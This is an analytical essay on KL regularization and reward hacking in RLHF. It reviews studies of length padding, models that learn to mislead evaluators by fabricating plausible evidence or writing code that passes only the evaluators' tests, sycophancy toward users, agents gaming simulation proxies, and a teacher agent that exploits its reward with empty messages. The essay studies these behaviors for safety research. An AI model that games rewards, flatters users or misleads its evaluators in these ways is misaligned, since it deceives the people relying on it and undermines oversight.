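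## Whether likely behavior is behavior on the intended causal path

A reward for length can make careful answers more common without rewarding care. An improvement in the true goal therefore doesn't show how the proxy rose. The third premise of the reply from closeness is a claim about how it rose, namely that behavior near the base policy is mostly on-path. This could mean that most responses near the base policy are on-path, or that on-path responses supply most of the gain in proxy reward. A policy can easily meet the first condition without meeting the second.

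### The responses and the gain

In the four-type example at β = 2, the optimized policy is 0.03 nats from the base policy. Of its responses, 96% are ordinary or better answers and 4% are padded or exploit the reward model, so the premise holds for responses. Multiplying each type's change in probability by its proxy reward shows whether the premise also holds for the gain in expected proxy reward.

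| | Change in probability (percentage points) | Proxy reward | Contribution to the proxy gain | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | +4.3 | 1 | 0.043 | 43% |
| Padded | +1.4 | 1.2 | 0.017 | 17% |
| Exploit | +0.5 | 8 | 0.040 | 40% |

Ordinary answers score zero and lose the 6.2 points that the other kinds gain, so the split counts each extra response of another kind as replacing an ordinary one.

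Padding and the exploit together supply about 57% of the proxy gain. The expected true value still rises, from 0.080 to 0.097, because the extra good answers add 0.043 and the extra exploits subtract only 0.025. A developer who checked quality before and after training would correctly conclude that the chatbot had improved, but could easily attribute the whole rise in reward to better answers, which produced less than half of it.

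A stronger penalty lowers the off-path share, but not to zero. The share is 48% at β = 2.5, where the expected true value peaks, and 36% at β = 5. It approaches 31% as β grows without limit and the policy hardly moves. In that limit, padding alone supplies 25% of the gain and the exploit 6%. Staying very close to the base policy therefore nearly eliminates the exploit's contribution, but padding is already common in the base policy, and its share rises.

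### Choosing long answers and lengthening answers

Real responses aren't labeled by route, so researchers have to infer the route from features such as length. Suppose that informativeness, the amount of relevant material in an answer, affects both its length and its quality, and that length affects the reward model's score but not quality. Length then predicts quality, because longer answers are usually more informative, but adding words to an answer without adding relevant material doesn't improve it.

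The earlier example of careful and careless answers has this structure if the careful answers are the informative ones. The base policy gives long answers 40% of the time. Three quarters of its long answers are careful, compared with a third of its short ones. Suppose the developer wants only long answers.

The developer could sample from the base policy and throw away the short answers. This selection doesn't change how often long answers are careful, so 75% of the answers users see are careful, up from 50%.

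Alternatively, a script could append filler to every short answer. In causal inference this is a surgical intervention, which sets one variable directly, cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves the rest of the causal diagram unchanged. Every answer is now long, but only 50% are careful, as before. Length and care are no longer correlated because informativeness no longer determines length. Any effect of length would remain, but length has no effect in this example.

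The developer could also retrain the chatbot to write long answers. This soft intervention changes the probabilities of responses without fixing any feature by hand. It doesn't change anything that comes after the response, so a given answer has the same quality and gets the same score as before. The correlations among the responses' features can increase or decrease, depending on what the chatbot learns to write.

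RL fine-tuning is a soft intervention. Its exact optimum under a KL penalty matches a graded form of selection, because responses with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. If the reward depends only on length, the share of long answers that are careful stays at 75% for every value of β. Best-of-n is pure selection. But RL training adjusts weights that the network uses for all its responses, so it can instill a general habit, such as ending every answer with a summary. This has much the same effect as the script that appends filler.

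A KL penalty slightly helps the defender of closeness. Selecting the long answers produces a policy 0.92 nats from the base policy. Padding every short answer produces one at least 1.06 nats away, because it makes careless long answers five times as common as they were. Both policies earn the same reward for length, so the penalized objective is at least 0.14β higher for selection. This incentive is small, and a policy that gives only long answers and stays within about 1.2 nats of the base policy can give careful answers anywhere from 40% to nearly 100% of the time.

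### Four Goodhart failures, two of which look alike

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the difference between selecting and intervening to sort the ways in which a proxy can fail:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the errors in it.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to a region where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were.
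- Causal: an intervention breaks the connection between the measure and the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

The causal failure requires an intervention. If someone misreads the causal diagram but only selects among existing options, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the result as regressional or extremal. Choosing long answers is therefore a different kind of failure from padding short ones, although the reward model's error is the same in both cases. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which affect two tests at once and so weaken the remaining correlation between the scores, and another who changes the grades. Padding is closer to training test-taking skills, and editing the ratings file is closer to changing the grades.

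In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply this taxonomy to reward models and use the same example of length and informativeness. They treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and remark that the two would behave similarly in their experiments, where they track a gold reward as the policy moves away from the base policy.

A small calculation shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Let quality be informativeness plus an independent influence, and let length be informativeness plus a different independent influence, where informativeness and both influences are normally distributed with variance 1. If the reward is length, answers that score one point above average have an expected quality half a point above average. The same is true if the reward is instead quality plus random error with variance 2. But improving an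 answer without lengthening it raises its score only under the noisy reward, where quality causes the score.

Gao and colleagues also prove, under fairly mild assumptions about the noise, that a purely regressional failure never makes the gold reward fall as the proxy rises. The gold reward still rises, but by less than the proxy does. An off-path gain through a shared cause looks the same, so measuring the proxy and the gold reward cannot establish which causal path produced the gain, even when both rise. That requires experiments that hold one feature fixed or change it separately.

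### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of answer length on reward from other effects. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO (proximal policy optimization, then the usual RL algorithm for RLHF) on three tasks: WebGPT (long-form questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes), and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences). They sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. The rest of the gain came from answers becoming longer. Their main runs used a KL coefficient of 0.04, and they repeated the experiment at 0.12.

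| | Share of reward gain due to length, β = 0.04 | Same, β = 0.12 | Average tokens before RL | After, β = 0.04 | After, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 98% | 85% | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack | 47% | 44% | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 73% | 81% | 59 | 94 | 97 |

Tripling the penalty cut the average WebGPT answer almost back to its original length, but 85% of the smaller gain in reward still came from length, and on RLCD that share rose. In the four-type example, a strong enough penalty made most of the gain on-path, but on these two tasks most of the gain still came from length at the higher penalty. The higher penalty also made the answers worse according to language-model judges, who preferred them to those of the main runs only 43% to 45% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found that penalties above 0.12 interfered with training.

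These shares are not exactly off-path shares. An answer may be longer because it contains more information, which makes part of the gain legitimate, and a gain among answers of similar length may come from a confident tone. Comparing answers of equal length removes length as a source of gain but does not separate the remaining sources.

Singhal and colleagues' experiment with a reward for length alone gives more support for staying close to the base policy. They gave the highest reward to answers of a target length and trained with and without a KL penalty. On WebGPT, the penalized policy averaged 118 tokens per answer and beat the supervised model in 56% of simulated comparisons, while the unpenalized policy averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. The gap was larger on RLCD, where the penalized policy won 64% with an average of 98 tokens and the unpenalized policy won 51% with 163. On Stack, the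 penalty made almost no difference. They hypothesize that repetitive filler would have moved the policy far from its base, so the penalty pushed training toward longer answers that were also more descriptive. If they are right, the penalty preserved the base policy's correlation between length and content, as selection would have.

Language-model judges may overrate length, but that bias cannot explain why they preferred the shorter of the two sets of answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that staying near the base policy can protect the true goal, but not the claim about the intended causal path, because the reward in these runs was only length.

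### Approval without correctness

Because raters make mistakes, answers can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human approval and correctness separately, before and after PPO. In a reading task, evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer and supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In a programming task, they had ten minutes and could run tests. The reading models trained on either a task-specific reward model or a general one based on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site. The programming reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program.

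| | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading models fabricated more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

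Taken at face value, these results are the clearest example of an off-path gain under ordinary training. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the finding may be due to major bugs. They reviewed the code and reran the reading task with the general reward. They report that the original setup cut off inputs, so the policy could not learn to be right and learned to be persuasive. When they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and made minor fixes, the reward hacking disappeared, though the model still learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the bugs, training instead appeared to raise correctness greatly. Inputs were also cut off in about 35% of the programming task's prompts, but they did not rerun that task.

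Wen and colleagues had checked their setup by training on correctness, which raised correctness and increased false approvals much less. This control is evidence that their models could learn something about the task, but the corrected run is more direct evidence about the general reward model, and the original result for that condition should probably be set aside. The programming result is weaker than it first looked, but it has not been refuted. Chandna and colleagues also say they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

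Defenders of closeness can learn from this dispute that the base policy, penalty and reward don't by themselves determine whether a chatbot earns reward by being correct or by being persuasive. The same kind of training seems to produce correctness when the chatbot has the information it needs to be right, and persuasion when it doesn't. So the route to reward also depends on which improvements the chatbot is able to make.

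### Agreement with the user

With flattery, the bias clearly begins with the raters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also tracked a 52-billion-parameter assistant during RL against a preference model of the same size. The assistant increasingly tailored its feedback and its factual answers to the user's opinions, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

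The effect depends on the reward model. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that RL against a reward model called Starling-RM raised sycophancy only slightly, and that best-of-n selection did not appear to make feedback more sycophantic. One suggested reason is that Starling-RM learned from machine-generated preferences. Another is that its training data rewarded truthfulness strongly enough to compete with agreement.

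In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues ran a test that gets closer to the causal question. They took factual questions and added a false suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge a first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to produce 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Because they controlled agreement by instruction, they could compare the reward models' scores for endorsing and correcting the error. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

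They next ran best-of-n on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, without instructing it to agree or disagree. More samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher, which were a large minority, and reduced it on the rest. An average over all prompts could therefore show honesty improving even though the reward gain on some of them came from telling users what they wanted to hear. The instructions may also have changed tone or length, so the test doesn't isolate agreement perfectly, but it correctly predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

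Their theory also implies that closeness should work well when the base policy already gives the correct answer regardless of the user's opinion. When the reward only mildly favors agreement, the rise in agreement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base policy's probability of agreeing. Suppose agreement scores one point higher than correction and β is 2. A base policy that agrees with false claims 10% of the time moves to 15.5%, while one that agrees 1% of the time moves to only 1.6%.

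Researchers have not settled how often pretrained models are sycophantic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but an attempt to replicate this on OpenAI's base models failed. The paper also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, while greater scale and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

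### Rewards that ignore the wrong features

The studies of length and agreement suggest adjusting the reward rather than the KL penalty. In one test, Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the supervised model, and judges preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. Tripling the KL coefficient on the same task had left answers at 250 tokens and lowered their quality. But balancing did not work as well on other datasets. On WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the scores still correlated strongly with length.

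More recent work tries to build the causal diagram into the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a training term that enforces counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer's score should stay the same if only an irrelevant attribute had been different. If length is the irrelevant attribute, the model should no longer score an answer higher for added words, but it can still score it higher for the information that made it long. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts. One holds causal factors, which should be enough to predict the reward, and the other holds attributes such as length and style.

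Both methods depend on what counts as irrelevant. Length is a fairly easy case, because few raters would defend choosing an answer for its word count. Agreement is harder. If people choose answers because they agree with them, agreement is a cause of human preference, and a perfect causal model of preference would keep it. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preferences themselves, not an error in modeling them. A developer who wants accurate answers has to decide that this cause of approval shouldn't count, because the preference data don't show which causes should.

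Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that would stop optimization from increasing agreement with false claims. On prompts that contain a false claim, they subtract a penalty from every agreeing response:

penalty = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero. Otherwise the penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by m₀/m₁, which makes the two averages equal, so agreement stays exactly as common as it was under the base policy. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and optimization may find flaws in that too. It also preserves whatever flattery the base policy had to begin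 with.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* reports a practical version, in which a simple classifier checks the reward model's internal activations for signs of sycophancy and its output is used to penalize the reward. Selecting responses with the penalized reward reduced sycophancy more than selecting them with the original reward. As with balanced preference data, the protection came from information about the unwanted route.

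### Honest answers are likelier than exploits

A defender of closeness can accept all this and still point out that honest, competent answers are far more probable under the base policy than bizarre exploits. In the four-type example, ordinary and better answers together are 9,800 times as likely as the exploit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of their environment, makes the compatible point about Goodhart's law that typical outputs avoid the extremal failure and that optimizing too hard leads away from them.

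This is a good reason to expect few bizarre exploits from a lightly optimized model, and the experiments above partly support this expectation. With a KL penalty, even a reward for length alone produced answers that judges liked. In the corrected reading experiment, a model that could learn to be right apparently did, and on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts the reward favored correcting the user.

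However, the comparison between honest answers and bizarre exploits leaves out common off-path habits such as padding and flattery. Ordinary answers make up most of the honest behavior in the example, but they don't raise the proxy, so they can't explain its gain. Among the responses that do raise it, better answers are four times as likely as off-path ones, not 9,800 times. Since padding and flattery are also typical, staying close to typical behavior doesn't remove them.

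A more competent base policy also doesn't necessarily make the gain more on-path. Suppose the chatbot's ordinary answers are already so good that the share of its responses that are noticeably better falls from 8% to 1%, while padding and the exploit remain as common as before. Under a very strong penalty, the off-path share of the proxy gain then rises from 31% to 78%. The users have a better chatbot, but there is less room for optimization to produce real improvements. Gao and colleagues observed something similar when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less gold reward from optimization, but the gap that opened between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller policy's.

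## What a small KL divergence guarantees about the true goal

A developer who can't tell how the proxy reward rose would still want some assurance that the true goal did not suffer. Several theorems address this using the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. Some limit how much behavior can change or how much harm can grow. Others show that a policy can stay extremely close to its base and still earn an enormous proxy reward without advancing the true goal. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the reward and bound different quantities.

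### How far a probability can move

The simplest guarantee comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call a wrong response a hack if the check accepts it. They derive a limit on the growth of hacks in two steps.

The first step limits the divergence. Training starts at the base policy, where the KL divergence is zero, and climbs an objective equal to the acceptance rate minus β times the divergence. Exact gradient ascent never lowers this objective, so a higher acceptance rate has to pay for any divergence that builds up. Since the acceptance rate can't exceed 1,

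KL ≤ (1 − initial acceptance rate) / β

If the base policy passes the check 40% of the time and β is 1, the trained policy stays within 0.6 nats of the base policy. The same limit applies to the exact optimum, because it must score at least as well as the base policy.

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about how much two distributions can disagree on the probability of an event:

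change in hack probability ≤ √(KL/2)

At a divergence of 0.6 nats, hacks can become at most 55 percentage points more common. Keeping the change within one point requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats, which the first step guarantees only if β is at least 3,000. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 percentage points, so from there on it rules out nothing. The first step would allow 15 nats with the coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used in their length experiments, though they used a different kind of reward.

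Pinsker's square-root bound is also loose for rare behavior. At half a nat, it allows the exploit in the four-type example to rise from 0.01% of responses to about 50%. The exact formula for the minimum KL divergence needed to make a rare behavior more common allows only about 9%. At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no limit at all, but the KL limit still holds the exploit to about 28%, a rate few developers would accept.

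The same bound applies to the true goal if its possible values lie in a known range. The expected true value can then change by at most the square root times the width of that range. In the four-type example, true value runs from −5 to 1, so the width is 6. At β = 2, where the divergence is 0.03 nats, the expected true value could have moved by up to 0.75 in either direction, but it rose by less than 0.02.

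The main weakness is that the change can go in either direction. Moya and colleagues stress that the penalty controls how much the policy changes but does not determine whether hacks become more or less common. The penalty depends only on the two policies, so swapping which accepted responses are right and which are wrong would not change it. They illustrate the problem with a related penalty that keeps the relative probability of two accepted responses near its reference value. If the policy has already learned to favor the right response more strongly than the reference does, this penalty pulls it back toward the reference and makes errors more common.

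### Quantilizers

Limiting how much optimization can multiply any response's probability gives a stronger guarantee against harm. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer for this purpose. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer takes the action with the highest proxy score, while a q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

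Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every action y. Let c(y) be a hidden cost that the proxy overlooks and that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) · c(y)

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it was under the base policy. Nobody needs to know what the cost is or which actions carry it. The KL divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1.

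In the four-type example, the better, padded and exploit responses make up exactly the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer gives better answers 80% of the time, padded ones 19.9% and the exploit 0.1%. Its expected true value is about 0.80, ten times that of the base policy. The β = 1 optimum stays closer to the base policy but lowers true value. With q = 0.0001, however, the quantilizer always produces the exploit, and expected harm is 10,000 times that of the base policy, the most the bound allows.

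The guarantee depends on the base policy's expected cost being small. According to the post *when to use quantilization*, a teacher may forget to include some failures in a reward function but should not leave out the mistakes they often make. The post also cites an argument by V. Kosoy that quantilizers give the best lower bound on true value in Taylor's original setting, where the hidden cost can be any function that is never negative. The guarantee protects much less against bad habits that are common in the base policy. If the base policy flatters one user in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer can flatter everyone without violating the bound.

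Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because it never multiplies a response's probability by more than a factor of n. For the KL-penalized optimum, the limit on this factor depends on the range of the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor is at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reward model's scores have no upper limit, there is no such bound in advance.

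Long tasks weaken the guarantee if the system applies the rule at each step. An agent that draws from the top tenth of its options ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as before. Drawing once from the top tenth of complete plans keeps the factor at ten, but the agent then has to rank complete plans before it acts.

### Correlated proxies

Neither bound depends on how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds this information by assuming that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. It defines reward hacking as the optimized policy earning less true reward than the base policy, which is a narrower definition than the one used so far.

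Their distance is also different. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions that it encounters over time, with later steps discounted. For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, it is simply the distribution of prompts and replies. They compare occupancy measures with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · [ π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ]

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so a response that has become a thousand times more common counts for far more. The theorem is

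(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

where the σ's are standard deviations under the base policy.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy. Subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). If the average proxy reward rises by more than that, the average true reward must have risen too.

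In the four-type example, the correlation under the base policy is 0.76. The table compares the theorem's guarantee with the actual change in expected true value.

| | β = 5 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from base (nats) | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| χ² from base | 0.006 | 0.29 | 405 |
| Guaranteed change in true value | at least +0.009 | at least −0.014 | at least −2.8 |
| Actual change | +0.014 | +0.018 | −0.94 |

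At β = 5 the theorem guarantees most of the improvement in true value. At β = 2 the true value is higher still, but the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. At β = 1 nearly all of the χ² divergence comes from the exploit.

To use the theorem, a developer has to estimate the correlation by judging the true quality of a sample of base-policy responses. A sample of 1,000 would usually contain no exploits, and the estimate would then be 0.84. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy would improve both rewards, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy.

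They tested several penalties in simulations where the true reward was known. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the glucose simulation, the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In the pandemic policy simulation, the proxy left out political downsides. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model stood in for the true goal. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

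| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between action distributions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that staying close can protect the true goal. But these results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength, though Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² and occupancy penalties worked across a wider range of settings.

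### Small changes at every step

The glucose result shows how a KL penalty on actions alone can fail. The trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its choices looked similar in any given situation. But over time the small reductions took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which seldom happened under the base policy.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it can't leave. Doubling the chance to 0.2% adds only about 0.0004 nats of KL divergence per step, but it halves the average time before the agent enters that state, from 1,000 steps to 500. Laidlaw and colleagues use a state of this kind in a proof. For KL, χ² or any other divergence in the same family, and for any scaling of the penalty, they construct an environment where the proxy is correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet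 some policy raises the penalized objective and lowers the true reward.

A single reply from a chatbot doesn't have this problem. If each token is treated as an action, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given piece of text, so the total KL divergence is the same whether one compares actions or occupancy measures. Which one is compared does matter for agents whose environment responds to them, though much still depends on whether developers look at the average divergence per step or the total. In the slipping example, the total is about 0.19 nats over the time before the agent slips.

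### Heavy-tailed errors

The least favorable results concern heavy-tailed rewards, which are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. City sizes and financial returns are common examples, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. They construct such a policy by making responses with rewards above a very high threshold slightly more common. The higher the threshold, the less often the policy needs to produce these responses to reach a given average reward.

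For example, suppose that a response's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. This is a Pareto distribution with an average of 2. A reward above 10,000 has a probability of one in 100 million, and such rewards average 20,000. Raising the probability of this event to one in 1,000 adds 0.001 · 20,000 = 20 to the average, so the average reward goes from 2 to about 22. The divergence is

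0.001 · ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0105 nats

Raising the threshold to one million and the probability of exceeding it to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

With a light-tailed exponential distribution, the same method requires a large KL divergence. If the average is again 2, making rewards above 10,000 occur once in 1,000 responses requires about 5 nats and adds only 10 to the average. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. This fits Kwa and colleagues' second theorem, under which a limit on KL also limits the average of a light-tailed reward, and the possible gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. Their third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models by changing the probability of each complete text according to its reward alone.

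The reweighting formula fails in the heavy-tailed case because its normalizing sum Z is infinite however strong the penalty. The penalized objective then has no maximum. Real language models write texts of limited length, so their rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues argue that a reward can behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

Suppose the extreme rewards in the Pareto example are errors, and the responses that earn them are no better than average. The proxy reward then rises elevenfold while the expected true value stays the same. The policy ends up no better than the base model, which is what Kwa and colleagues mean by catastrophic Goodhart. The square-root bound still applies, so if true value lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0105 nats can't lower its expectation by more than about 0.07. A small KL divergence therefore rules out a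 large loss in this case, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. If the harm is heavy-tailed, however, the first theorem applies to the harm as well, and a small divergence no longer limits its expected size.

The fourth theorem is favorable. Suppose the proxy is the sum of true value and error. If both are light-tailed, they are independent under the base policy, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value under the optimum grows without bound as the penalty weakens. The reweighting formula suggests why. The exponential of a sum is a product, so independence lets the optimizer reweight true value and error separately, and true value rises as much as it would without the error. For example, if both are normally distributed, with variance 1 for true value and 4 for error, the optimum at β = 1 raises the average true value by 1 and the average error by 4, so a fifth of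 the proxy gain is a real improvement.

### Are reward models light-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

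Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, but its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. The KL penalty would work very well here, because the exploit is so improbable under the base model that using it adds a lot of KL divergence for little reward.

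These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart isn't how current reward models fail, at least for the models and searches in the study. A stronger search might find worse sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Developers can also limit the reward to a fixed range, which removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort a reward whose extremes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both were clipped to the same reward.

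Independence is the harder condition to meet. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the fourth theorem would rule out the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, and they show that even limited dependence can remove the guarantee. Suppose that the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any error. Very high scores then come mostly from middling answers whose errors are large and positive, so stricter selection keeps the average quality in the middling range instead of raising it indefinitely. They conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain how well RLHF has worked.

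### The model and the people it imitates

All of these results measure distance from the base policy, but we trust that policy because it learned from people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to a model of human behavior but infinitely far from human behavior itself.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't guarantee that a third is small. Suppose the people in the training data never edit the ratings file, but the model trained on that data does so with a probability of one in 10,000. By the usual measure, the model imitates them very well. If optimization then raises the probability to 1%, the resulting policy's divergence from the model is about 0.04 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

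A careful learner has to assign such actions some probability, since it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized one, Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In their main theorem, they prove that when something happens for the first time, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward from then on while staying within a fixed KL divergence of this learner.

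The proof pairs each program with a variant that behaves identically until the new event occurs and pursues the reward afterward. The data fit both equally well, because the two have made the same predictions so far. The variant needs only enough extra code to recognize the event, state the reward and search for a good plan. If that code takes 20 bits, the variants together have about a millionth of the originals' weight, and following the plan with certainty produces a KL divergence of about 14 nats. This total covers the agent's whole remaining life and doesn't depend on how well the humans behaved.

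More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple, unseen events that could serve as a trigger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

The theorem is about what is possible for an ideal learner that no computer can run. It also doesn't show that the high-reward policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from other work on imperfect reward functions. Someone who defends staying close to the pretrained policy could reasonably doubt that real language models contain such variants.

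### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for positive replies from the student. An ordinary KL penalty had proved hard to tune. It stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they capped the policy's total KL divergence from the base policy over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

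With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into the 256-token limit. The first few empty messages used much of the agent's budget, but later ones added little KL divergence, because Mixtral gives high probability to continuing an established pattern. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

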